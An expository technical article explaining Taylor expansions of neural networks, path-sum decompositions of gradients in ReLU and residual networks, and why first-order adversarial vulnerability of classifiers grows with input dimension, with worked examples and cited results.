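# Taylor expansions of neural networks: input sensitivity, computation paths and adversarial robustness

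## Small input changes, computation paths and Taylor's theorem

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near one point by a polynomial whose coefficients come from the function's derivatives at that point. A neural network is a function, and an image classifier, for instance, maps one number per pixel and colour to one score per label. Its full formula may contain millions of terms, but a short polynomial can often approximate it near any single input (the expansion point). The polynomial's terms show which input values the output depends on most and which parts of the network carry that dependence.

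Trained networks can mislabel an image they had classified correctly after a change too small for a person to notice, and much of the interest in such expansions comes from this defect. Taylor expansions are most accurate for small changes, so it is natural to look for the cause in the derivatives at the original image.

### Layers, activation functions and residual blocks

A feedforward network alternates two operations. A linear map multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds a vector of learned offsets. An activation function, a fixed nonlinear function of one variable, then acts on each entry separately. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, write layer l as

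z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾,  a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(z⁽ˡ⁾),

where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input x and the last layer omits σ. Each entry of a⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of one unit, or neuron. The whole network is the composition of its layers. Without the activation functions that composition would collapse into a single linear map, and a first-order expansion would reproduce it exactly.

How the Taylor expansion behaves depends on whether σ is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order at every point. Two smooth choices are tanh, which rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. ReLU, which is max(0, z), has slope 0 for negative z, slope 1 for positive z, and no derivative at zero. The graph of a ReLU network is therefore made of flat pieces joined at creases. As long as the same units stay active (receive a positive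 input), the output is a linear function of x, and the set of inputs for which this holds is called a linear region. Within a region, the first-order expansion is exact. The slope jumps at a crease, but the derivatives at a point x inside the region give no information about the jump. In a smooth network the slope changes gradually, and the higher derivatives describe how it changes.

Many of the deepest networks, transformers among them, also use residual blocks. An ordinary layer replaces its input with its output, whereas a residual block adds its output to what it received. In the notation of Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, block i computes yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), where fᵢ is itself a small network. Writing out two blocks gives

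y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

Veit and colleagues read such a formula as a collection of paths. At every block the signal either goes through fᵢ or skips it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Their 54-block image classifier has about 18 quadrillion. An ordinary network can also be split into paths, each of which passes through one neuron per layer, so they all have the same length. A "computation path" can be a path through blocks or through neurons.

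The wiring diagram shows the paths through the network, but working out how much of the output belongs to each path requires an expansion. In the formula above, f₂ acts on a sum, and a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values, so the part of y₂ that went through both blocks cannot be separated directly. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, separate it with a Taylor expansion, which turns f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) into f₂(y₀) + f₂′(y₀) f₁(y₀) plus higher-order terms. The two-block term is therefore the derivative of f₂ at y₀ applied to f₁(y₀), not f₂(f₁(y₀)) as the diagram might suggest.

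### Perturbations, budgets and margins

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network misclassifies, where x is a correctly classified input and δ is a small perturbation. A norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and a budget ε limits it, so the attacker may choose any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The literature mostly uses two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the δᵢ². Take a handwritten digit from MNIST, an image of 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets every pixel shift by a tenth of the full range at once, which looks like a faint veil over the whole picture. This change has an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. But an ℓ2 limit of 2.8 also allows seven pixels to go from fully black to fully white while the other 777 stay the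 same. Neither norm measures what people notice. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, call the search for a norm that matches human perception a project in its own right.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the first explanation based on linearity, which is that many tiny input changes, each pushing the score the same way, add up to a large change in the score.

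Goodfellow and colleagues started with a linear score w·x with n inputs. Setting each component δᵢ of the perturbation to ε times the sign of wᵢ raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn if the weights have average size m. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is. They argued that trained networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights in this way, so its effects mostly cancel. In experiments on MNIST by Szegedy and colleagues, accuracy was still about 50% under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced it to zero.

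*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on ReLU networks. It found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions, with more creases along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This contradicts a strict reading of the explanation, in which the network is linear between the two points. The network's output could still end up close to what its initial slope predicts, even after many bends, but only measurement can show how close.

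A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so an attacker needs to change the difference between scores. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival class. It is positive at x, and the prediction changes when a perturbation brings it to zero. With many classes there is a margin for each rival, and the smallest matters most. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) therefore defines the margin as the score of the true class minus the largest rival score. It distinguishes this from the input margin, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. We want to know the input margin, but working it out from the easily computed output margin requires information about how fast the network's scores change with the input.

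### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden tanh units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂).

We treat f as a margin, so an attack succeeds when f reaches 0. The hidden units are A = tanh(x₁ + x₂) and B = tanh(x₁ − x₂). At the expansion point (0.5, 0), both receive 0.5 and output 0.462, so f = 2 × 0.462 − 0.462 = 0.462.

Four paths lead from the inputs to the output:

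- x₁ enters A with weight 1, and A enters the output with weight 2.
- x₂ enters A with weight 1, and A enters the output with weight 2.
- x₁ enters B with weight 1, and B enters the output with weight −1.
- x₂ enters B with weight −1, and B enters the output with weight −1.

The two paths from x₁ have opposite effects on the output, because raising x₁ raises both units and the output subtracts B. The two paths from x₂ change the output in the same direction, because the minus signs into and out of B cancel.

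This difference affects how far each input must move. With x₂ fixed at 0, the formula reduces to tanh(x₁), so x₁ has to fall from 0.5 to 0 before the margin vanishes. With x₁ fixed, a fall of about 0.191 in x₂ is enough. If both inputs fall by the same amount, each needs to fall by only 0.132. That joint perturbation has ℓ∞ size 0.132 and ℓ2 size 0.187. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 can therefore succeed by changing both inputs, but not by changing only one.

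### Taylor's theorem and three uses of it

For a function of several variables, the first derivatives form a vector, the input gradient ∇f(x). (A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and these are the rows of its Jacobian.) The second derivatives form a square matrix, the Hessian H(x), which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. Folland, in *Higher-Order Derivatives and Taylor's Formula in Several Variables*, states the theorem for any order. To second order it reads

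f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ + R₂,

R₂ = ⅙ Σᵢⱼₖ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ∂ₖf(x + cδ) δᵢδⱼδₖ, for some c between 0 and 1.

Here f must have continuous third derivatives on a convex open region containing x and x + δ. The remainder R₂, written in Lagrange's form, is the true change in f minus the change given by the truncated expansion. If the expansion stops after the gradient term, the remainder is R₁ = ½ δᵀH(x + cδ)δ, generally with a different c.

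The proof reduces the problem to one variable. Let g(t) = f(x + tδ), so that g(0) is the original output and g(1) is the perturbed one. The chain rule gives g′(0) = ∇f(x)·δ and g″(0) = δᵀH(x)δ. Applying the one-variable Taylor theorem between t = 0 and t = 1 then gives the expansion of f(x + δ) around x.

For example, a single tanh unit with input 0.5 outputs 0.4621, and its first and second derivatives there are 0.7864 and −0.7269. If the input changes by −0.2, the first-order expansion gives 0.3048. The true value, tanh(0.3), is 0.2913, so the remainder is −0.0135. Adding the second-order term changes the approximation to 0.2903 and shrinks the remainder to 0.0010.

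The simplest way to use the theorem is to drop the remainder and keep the polynomial as an approximation. This requires only the derivatives at x, but they don't show when δ is too large for the approximation to hold. The only way to check is to run the network at x + δ and compare. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a first-order expansion to estimate how much an attack raises the loss, the error score that training minimises. They note that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, though the first-order term dominated in their experiments.

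An explanation divides the change into parts and assigns each part to something, such as an input or a computation path. In the small network, lowering x₁ by 0.2 reduces f by 0.171, which is the sum of a fall of 0.342 through unit A and a rise of 0.171 through unit B. An approximation could get the total right to three decimals without revealing either part. An explanation therefore also needs a rule for splitting the derivatives, which the chain rule supplies by writing the gradient as a sum over paths. It also needs a remainder that is small compared with the individual parts, because otherwise the remainder, which isn't assigned to any path, may be larger than the contributions being compared.

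A bound has to hold for every perturbation within the budget. The remainder depends on derivatives at an unknown point c between x and x + δ, and information about x alone doesn't determine them, so we need a limit on the next derivative over the whole region. For tanh, Sharifi and Fazlyab give 4/(3√3), about 0.770, as the largest size of the second derivative. A step of 0.2 therefore produces a first-order error of at most ½ × 0.770 × 0.2² = 0.0154, and the actual error of 0.0135 is within this bound. In Folland's general version, if no derivative of order k + 1 exceeds M in size anywhere in the region, the remainder after order k is at most M/(k + 1)! times (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|)ᵏ⁺¹.

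For a whole network, finding the limit is the hard part. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) adds ⅙L‖δ‖₂³ to a second-order expansion, where L is a limit on how fast the Hessian can change, and computes a valid L layer by layer. One can try to use such a bound to build a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. ReLU networks need a different method, because a unit that is inactive at x adds nothing to any derivative there, however large its outgoing weight, and a small perturbation may switch it on. One can instead limit the slope across the region. The smallest such limit is the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of input change, and it exists even if the function has creases.

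## The input gradient as a sum over computation paths

The only derivative in the first-order term of a Taylor expansion is the input gradient. By the chain rule, each entry of that gradient is a sum with one term for every computation path from the input entry to the output. This sum is exact at the expansion point for a network of any size, as long as the derivatives exist there.

### The path-sum formula

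Take a network with one hidden layer and one output,

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(zⱼ) + c,  zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ.

Suppose that xᵢ rises by a tiny amount t. The input to hidden unit j then rises by Wⱼᵢ t. The unit's output rises by that amount times the slope σ′(zⱼ), and the outgoing weight vⱼ multiplies the result once more. Adding the effects of all hidden units and dividing by t gives

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ σ′(zⱼ) Wⱼᵢ.

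Each value of j stands for one path, from xᵢ through unit j to the output. With a second hidden layer, each path runs through one unit in each layer and picks up another weight and another slope:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ Σⱼ vₖ σ′(zₖ⁽²⁾) Wₖⱼ⁽²⁾ σ′(zⱼ⁽¹⁾) Wⱼᵢ⁽¹⁾.

In a network of any depth, each path contributes the product of its weights and the activation slopes at its units, and the gradient entry is the sum of these contributions. The offsets bⱼ affect the gradient only through the slopes, because they help determine each zⱼ.

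The derivative of the output with respect to an earlier quantity is a sum over all directed paths between the two, where each path contributes the product of the local derivatives along it. This general formula applies to any calculation built from differentiable steps, including the attention and normalisation steps of a transformer. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) credits it to Bauer (1974).

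Listing the paths soon becomes impractical, since three hidden layers of 1,000 units each already give a billion paths from every input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds the sum without listing them. It works backwards from the output, and at each unit it adds up the contributions from later layers before multiplying by the next slope and weight. The total is the same because ab + ac = a(b + c), but the amount of computation grows only with the number of connections.

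We cannot tell from the total whether a few paths dominate it. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the additions in backpropagation with a maximum, which finds the single path with the largest contribution using the same amount of computation. A version that keeps the signs has to track both the largest and smallest values, because multiplying by a negative number turns one into the other. They applied the method to BERT, a transformer language model, on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. In the last self-attention layer, most of the gradient went through the keys of the subject's tokens, the vectors that determine how strongly other positions draw on those tokens.

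### Cancellation in the small network

In the network f(x₁, x₂) = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂), both hidden units receive 0.5 at the expansion point (0.5, 0). The slope of tanh at 0.5 is 0.786, so the four paths contribute as follows.

| Path | Product of weights | Slope at the unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → A → f | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.786 | +1.573 |
| x₁ → B → f | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 0.786 | −0.786 |
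| x₂ → A → f | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.786 | +1.573 |
| x₂ → B → f | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 0.786 | +0.786 |

Adding the two paths from each input gives the gradient (0.786, 2.359). The path from x₁ through B cancels half of the path through A, while the two paths from x₂ reinforce each other. The output is therefore three times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁, although the paths from both inputs have the same sizes. If the slopes stayed constant, lowering x₁ by 0.588 or x₂ by 0.196 would bring the margin to zero. The true distances are 0.5 for x₁ and 0.191 for x₂.

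Adding absolute values would hide this difference, because both inputs would score 2.359. It would also exaggerate the danger from an attack on both inputs at once. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the largest fall in the margin estimated from the gradient is (0.786 + 2.359)ε = 3.146ε, which reaches 0.462 at ε = 0.147. The absolute path values add up to 4.719ε, which reaches 0.462 at ε = 0.098. An attack actually needs a budget of at least 0.132 to succeed, so one with a budget of 0.1 fails even though the absolute path values predict success. Searching for the strongest path has a similar weakness, because from x₁ it returns the path through A, whose contribution of 1.573 is twice the whole gradient entry.

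### ReLU networks: path weight and path indicator

Since the slope of a ReLU unit is always 0 or 1, a path's contribution splits into two factors. The path weight wₚ is the product of the weights along path p, and it is the same for every input. The path indicator 1ₚ(x) equals 1 if every unit on the path is active at x, and 0 if any of them is inactive. The gradient becomes

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₚ wₚ 1ₚ(x),

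where the sum runs over the paths from xᵢ. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) uses this form, in which the gradient is the sum of the weights of all active paths. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same split to the output itself. There each path supplies a linear function of the input, and the indicator switches that function on or off. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extend the separation to networks with skip connections and pooling layers, though not to attention.

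Suppose the small network had ReLU units instead of tanh units. The paths from x₁ and x₂ through unit A would both have weight 2, and those through the other unit would have weights −1 and 1. At (0.5, 0) both units are active and the gradient is (1, 3). If x₂ falls below −0.5 while x₁ stays fixed, unit A switches off, both paths through it vanish, and the gradient becomes (−1, 1). The output now decreases as x₁ increases, even though the path weights have not changed. Within a linear region every indicator stays fixed, so the gradient is constant. At a crease, all the active paths through the switching unit appear or disappear together.

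Dropping the signs and the indicators leaves the sum of |wₚ| over all paths, called the L¹ path-norm. Gonon and colleagues prove that the output of a ReLU network can change by at most this sum times the ℓ∞ size of the input change. The path-norm also takes little compute. For a network without max-pooling or offsets, you can compute it by replacing each weight with its absolute value and running the network once on an input of all ones.

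For the small ReLU network, the path-norm is 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. The steepest true rate of change is 4, which occurs where the gradient is (1, 3) and both inputs increase. The path-norm is therefore a valid upper bound but 50% larger than necessary, because the two paths from x₁ have opposite signs and partly cancel when both are active. The gap can be much wider in a large network. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* shows that at random initialisation the path weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so they largely cancel when summed.

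### Grouping residual paths by order

A residual block adds fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) to its input yᵢ₋₁, so a small change u in the input changes the output by u + Jᵢu, where Jᵢ is the Jacobian of fᵢ at the activation yᵢ₋₁ that the block receives in an ordinary run of the network. For n blocks the chain rule gives

∂yₙ/∂y₀ = (I + Jₙ)(I + Jₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I + J₁),

where I is the identity matrix. With two blocks, multiplying out the brackets gives I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ terms, one for each way of choosing I or J from every bracket. Choosing J means that the path goes through the block, and choosing I means that it skips the block. Each Jᵢ is itself a sum over the neuron paths inside block i, so one path through blocks bundles many paths through neurons. As Boughammoura (2026), in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, points out, a plain layered network has only one path at this level,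 the product of all its layer Jacobians. The skip connections create the rest.

A network of 48 blocks has 281 trillion such terms. They become manageable when grouped by path order, the number of blocks that a path goes through. Let Sₖ be the sum of all products of k different block Jacobians, with later blocks on the left. Then

∂yₙ/∂y₀ = S₀ + S₁ + … + Sₙ,  S₀ = I.

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, computes each Sₖ with a dynamic programme, a method that builds the answer from stored answers to smaller problems. Let Sₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ be the sum of the order-k paths through the first m blocks. Any such path either skips block m or goes through it. If it skips the block, it was already an order-k path through the first m − 1 blocks. If it goes through, it extends a path of order k − 1 by the factor Jₘ. Therefore

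Sₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ = Sₖ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ + Jₘ Sₖ₋₁⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾,

starting from S₀⁽⁰⁾ = I, with every other sum at zero. After two blocks, the stored sums are I, J₁ + J₂ and J₂J₁. The third block changes the order-two sum to J₂J₁ + J₃(J₁ + J₂), so a single multiplication by J₃ extends two paths at once. For 48 blocks, the full table takes at most 1,176 matrix multiplications. Everett added up the orders and compared the total with the Jacobian from automatic differentiation, and the two agreed to a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁵.

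In a toy example, each of 48 blocks has the Jacobian 0.1 × I. An order-k path then contributes 0.1ᵏ × I, and there are C(48, k) such paths. The whole Jacobian is 1.1⁴⁸, or about 97, times the identity. Order zero contributes 1 of the 97, order one 4.8, order four 19.5 (the most of any order), and order ten only 0.65. The average path goes through 24 blocks, but the mean order weighted by contribution is 48 × 0.1/1.1, or about 4.4. Paths of order ten or less contribute 99.7% of the Jacobian, although they make up only 0.003% of all paths.

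In this case all the terms point the same way, so it makes sense to speak of each order's share. If every block's Jacobian is instead −0.1 × I, each order keeps the same size, but the odd orders become negative and the total falls to 0.9⁴⁸ = 0.006. Everett warns that although the matrices for the separate orders add up to the Jacobian, their norms do not add up to its norm. A chart of the norms shows how large each order is on its own, but not how much of the final sensitivity it accounts for, because orders may cancel.

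### Short paths in random and trained networks

Everett measured the norm of each order in randomly initialised residual MLPs, which are stacks of transformer feedforward blocks without the attention layers. The networks had 48 blocks, a width of 256 and ReLU units, and each block normalised its input. Everett averaged the results over eight random draws of the weights and the input. A factor β scaled each block's output before the network added it to the skip connection. With β = 1, order three had the largest norm. With β = 1/√48, about 0.14, order zero did, which consists of the single path that skips every block.

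This shift depends on the branch-to-skip ratio, which is the norm of βJᵢ divided by the norm of the identity. The size of a path of order k scales with the kth power of this ratio, so halving the ratio in every block halves the order-one paths and divides the order-ten paths by 1,024. At initialisation, the ratio depends on β and the scale α of the random weights. For a block with M weight matrices, Everett found that the mean order depends on β and α only through the product βαᴹ. With the usual two matrices per block, halving the initial weights therefore has the same effect on the mean order as dividing β by four.

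The placement of the normalisation also affects how much weight long paths carry. In Everett's networks the running sum yᵢ grows from block to block. Each block rescales its input to a standard size, so a fixed change in yᵢ has less effect on later blocks. By Everett's formula with β = α = 1, the ratio is about 0.71 in the first block and 0.14 in the last. If the network instead normalises the sum after each addition, as the original transformer did, the ratio stays constant and long paths keep more of their weight. Long paths multiply many block Jacobians, and each multiplication tends to squeeze different input changes into fewer output directions. In Everett's experiments this loss of directions became severe in deep networks that normalise after each addition, and the worst affected could not learn to classify images.

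These measurements describe untrained networks, and training changes how the paths combine. Everett checked this for order-one paths only, in two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by adding up the feedforward Jacobians of all blocks for one fixed prompt. Before training, the sum was the size expected if the Jacobians pointed in unrelated directions. After training, it was 1.78 times that size in the small model and 2.23 times in the medium one, where perfect alignment would have given 3.26 and 4.59. The order-one paths of a trained model therefore reinforce one another to some degree, so a calculation that assumes random directions underestimates their total.

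Early evidence on the higher orders in trained networks comes from Veit and colleagues, who ran images forward through their trained 54-block classifier, then sent the gradient back along one randomly chosen path at a time. They took 1,000 measurements for each path length. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They multiplied the typical size at each length by the number of paths of that length, and concluded that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

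That multiplication treats the paths of each length as if none cancelled. If they point in unrelated directions, the sum of N paths is only about √N times as large as one path, so the method overestimates the total most at the lengths with the most paths, around 27 blocks. Correcting for this would shift the profile towards even shorter paths, so the finding that short paths dominate probably still holds. Everett's method avoids the problem within each order because it adds the matrices before taking the norm.

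Training experiments support the same conclusion. Veit and colleagues retrained their network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, which kept almost all paths short. The error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. In *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*, Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025) kept the full forward pass but replaced the exact gradient with the sum over all paths through at most k blocks, raising k by one with each round of their algorithm. They report that a few rounds gave nearly the same final performance as training with the exact gradient on image classifiers and two transformer language models. This is stronger evidence than a chart of norms because the truncated sum includes any cancellation among the paths it keeps. But it concerns the gradient used to update weights, and a network might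 learn well from a gradient that leaves out part of its sensitivity to the input.

### The ensemble reading and the forward pass

Veit and colleagues concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate models whose answers are combined. Their main evidence came from deleting or reordering parts of trained networks. Deleting any one layer of VGG, an image classifier without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, even though it removes half of all paths. The residual network's error rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more blocks.

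However, Dherin and Munn note that the paths share parameters, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble. The paths also share activations. For example, the path for the term J₃J₁ skips block 2, but J₃ still depends on block 2, because the output of block 2 helps determine the input at which J₃ is evaluated.

The Jacobian splits exactly into 2ⁿ path terms using only first derivatives, because it is a product of matrices and matrix multiplication distributes over sums. Separating the paths in the forward pass takes a further Taylor expansion, and Dherin and Munn find that beyond second order its terms involve all the higher derivatives of the blocks. But the Jacobian's expansion describes only how the output responds to a small input change. If the last block adds a constant to the output, that constant can decide which label the network predicts, but it appears in no path of the Jacobian.

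### A contribution to the slope and the effect of a deletion

A path's share is its contribution to the local slope, not the amount by which the output would change without the path. The small tanh network shows the difference. Suppose we delete the path from x₁ through B by setting the weight from x₁ to B to zero. At (0.5, 0), the slope with respect to x₁ rises from 0.786 to 1.573, exactly as the path sum predicts. But unit B now receives 0 instead of 0.5, so its own slope rises from 0.786 to 1. The path from x₂ through B therefore contributes 1 instead of 0.786, although its weights have not changed. The output doubles from 0.462 to 0.924, and none of the four contributions measures this change.

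The same difference arises when whole blocks are deleted. In the toy network with Jacobians of 0.1 × I, deleting one block removes half of the paths but lowers the network's Jacobian by only a factor of 1.1, or 9%. This calculation is exact because the block Jacobians are fixed. In a trained network, deleting a block changes the activations that reach every later block, so the later Jacobians also change. Measuring the effect on the output then requires running the altered network, as Veit and colleagues did.

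## Why first-order sensitivity grows with the number of inputs

An attacker who may change every pixel slightly can use every entry of the input gradient at once, so the damage depends on the size and number of the entries. In a standard network, the entries shrink as images get bigger, but too slowly to offset the growing number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated that, for an image with d input values, the first-order effect of the worst small perturbation grows like √d.

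### The largest first-order change within a budget

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best attack sets δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ), which raises the loss by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same attack on a linear score, with the weight wᵢ in place of gᵢ. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation points along g and raises the loss by ε times the length of g.

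Both results are cases of one formula. The ℓp norm of δ is (Σᵢ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and if it may not exceed ε, Hölder's inequality gives

max g·δ = ε (Σᵢ|gᵢ|^q)^(1/q),  where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The sum on the right is the ℓq norm of the gradient, and the ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, also give the perturbation that reaches this maximum. It changes pixel i in proportion to |gᵢ|^(q/p). For p = ∞ the exponent is 0 and all pixels change by the same magnitude. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates on the few pixels with the largest gradient entries.

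The same reasoning gives an estimate of the input margin. To first order, the margin reaches zero at a distance equal to its value divided by the dual norm of g, where g is now the gradient of the margin. In the small tanh network at (0.5, 0), the margin is 0.462 and its gradient (0.786, 2.359) has length 2.487, so the estimated ℓ2 distance is 0.186. In the direction opposite the gradient, the true margin reaches zero at a distance of 0.175.

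Random noise changes the output far less than an attack with the same ε, because its effects mostly cancel. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ has a standard deviation of ε times the ℓ2 norm of g, whereas an attacker can make the sum equal ε times the ℓ1 norm. If all the entries of g are equally large, the ratio between the two is √d, or about 55 for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels (d = 3,072). Bastounis and colleagues cite a proof that linear and quadratic classifiers tolerate random perturbations larger than the worst-case ones by a factor proportional to √d. Geometrically, a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

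### One neuron with many inputs

To compare images of different sizes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the typical change per pixel fixed, so an ℓp budget grows like d^(1/p). If the gradient entries have a typical size s, their ℓq norm is about d^(1/q) s. Because 1/p + 1/q = 1, the product of the budget and this norm grows like d × s for any p. The entries would therefore have to shrink like 1/d for larger images to be no more vulnerable.

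A single neuron computes w·x from d inputs. Its weights are usually initialised with mean zero and variance 1/d, which keeps the output about as large as the individual inputs. With much smaller weights, the signal would shrink towards zero over many layers, and deep networks could not train. A typical weight therefore has size 1/√d, so if each input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the d contributions add up to a change of about ε√d in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to d because they treated the average weight magnitude as fixed.

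Going from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 colour images raises the number of inputs, d, from 3,072 to 196,608. The typical weight becomes 8 times smaller, but 64 times as many inputs contribute, so the predicted first-order damage becomes 8 times larger. The attacker then needs only an eighth of the change per pixel to move the output by the same amount.

### Why the number of paths cancels out

In a deep ReLU network each gradient entry is a sum over active paths, and wider or additional layers create many more paths. One might expect the gradient to grow with them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that at initialisation it doesn't, under these assumptions:

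- Each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and a path crosses each layer at most once.
- Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit it feeds. This is He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights leaving the same unit are uncorrelated.

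The proof squares the path sum and averages it over the random weights. Squaring produces a cross term for every pair of different paths. Two paths from the same input must diverge at some point, and the weights they take there are uncorrelated, so the cross term averages to zero and only the squares of the individual paths remain. Each step into a unit with n inputs multiplies a path's average square by 2/n for the weight and ½ for the ReLU, or 1/n in total.

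Suppose the network has d inputs, hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 units, and one output. Each path from an input to the output contributes 1/d × 1/1,000 × 1/500 to the average square of that input's gradient entry. Each input has 1,000 × 500 such paths, so the total is 1/d and a typical gradient entry has size 1/√d. If the output unit has no ReLU, the total is 2/d, but sensitivity grows with d at the same rate. Doubling a hidden layer's width doubles the number of paths and halves each path's contribution, so the total stays the same.

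For irregular layouts, the proof uses a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, with each unit's incoming connections equally likely to be followed. The probability of following a given path is the product of the factors 1/n, which is also that path's contribution to the average square. Since the walk must end at some input, these probabilities add up to 1. The squared length of the gradient of each class score therefore averages 1, whatever the layout. If all inputs have the same kinds of paths to the output, each contributes 1/d of this average. Fully connected networks meet this condition exactly, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over the image, meet it except near the edges.

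The loss gradient combines the gradients of the class scores and has the same dependence on d. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, weights each rival class by its predicted probability, so the loss gradient is small when the network assigns the correct class a probability near 1. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes the loss gradient but not the predicted class, so the loss gradient is only an indirect measure of how far an input is from the decision boundary.

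Average pooling violates the third assumption. A pooling unit replaces a group of a values by their mean, so each of its weights is 1/a, smaller than the 1/√a of random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated that each such layer divides the gradient by √a. A network that shrank the image to one value per channel by average pooling alone would avoid the √d growth. The team tested this by training 20 networks per design on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The networks with average pooling were more robust than those that shrank the image by skipping positions or taking maxima, but less robust than predicted, because their gradients had grown about tenfold during training.

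### Proofs for random networks

A large gradient at x doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists, since the gradient may change before the score has moved far enough to change the prediction. Bounding that change is the hard part of the proof in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021).

Bartlett and colleagues start with a linear function w·x whose weight vector has a random direction. When the input dimension d is large, w is nearly perpendicular to x, so the output is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A step parallel to w changes the output by ‖w‖ per unit of length, so a step of length about ‖x‖/√d is enough to flip its sign. A step of the same size along the gradient also works for a ReLU network if the gradient hardly changes over that distance. To show that it hardly changes, they write the difference between the gradients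 at two nearby points as a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains the units in that layer that switch on or off between the points. They then show that the sum is small compared with the gradient.

Their theorem covers networks of fixed depth with independent Gaussian weights, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. For any nonzero input x with d coordinates, with high probability, a step along the gradient of length at most C/√d times the length of x flips the sign of the output, where C is a constant that depends on the depth. The factor 1/√d is 1.8% for a 32 × 32 colour image and 0.23% for a 256 × 256 one. The depth must be limited because a random ReLU network whose depth grows like a power of d computes an almost constant function, so a small step would not flip the sign of its output.

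*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that later proofs dropped the conditions on width. A 2025 proof extended the result to convolutional networks, but it needs a larger perturbation than necessary and does not show how to find it.

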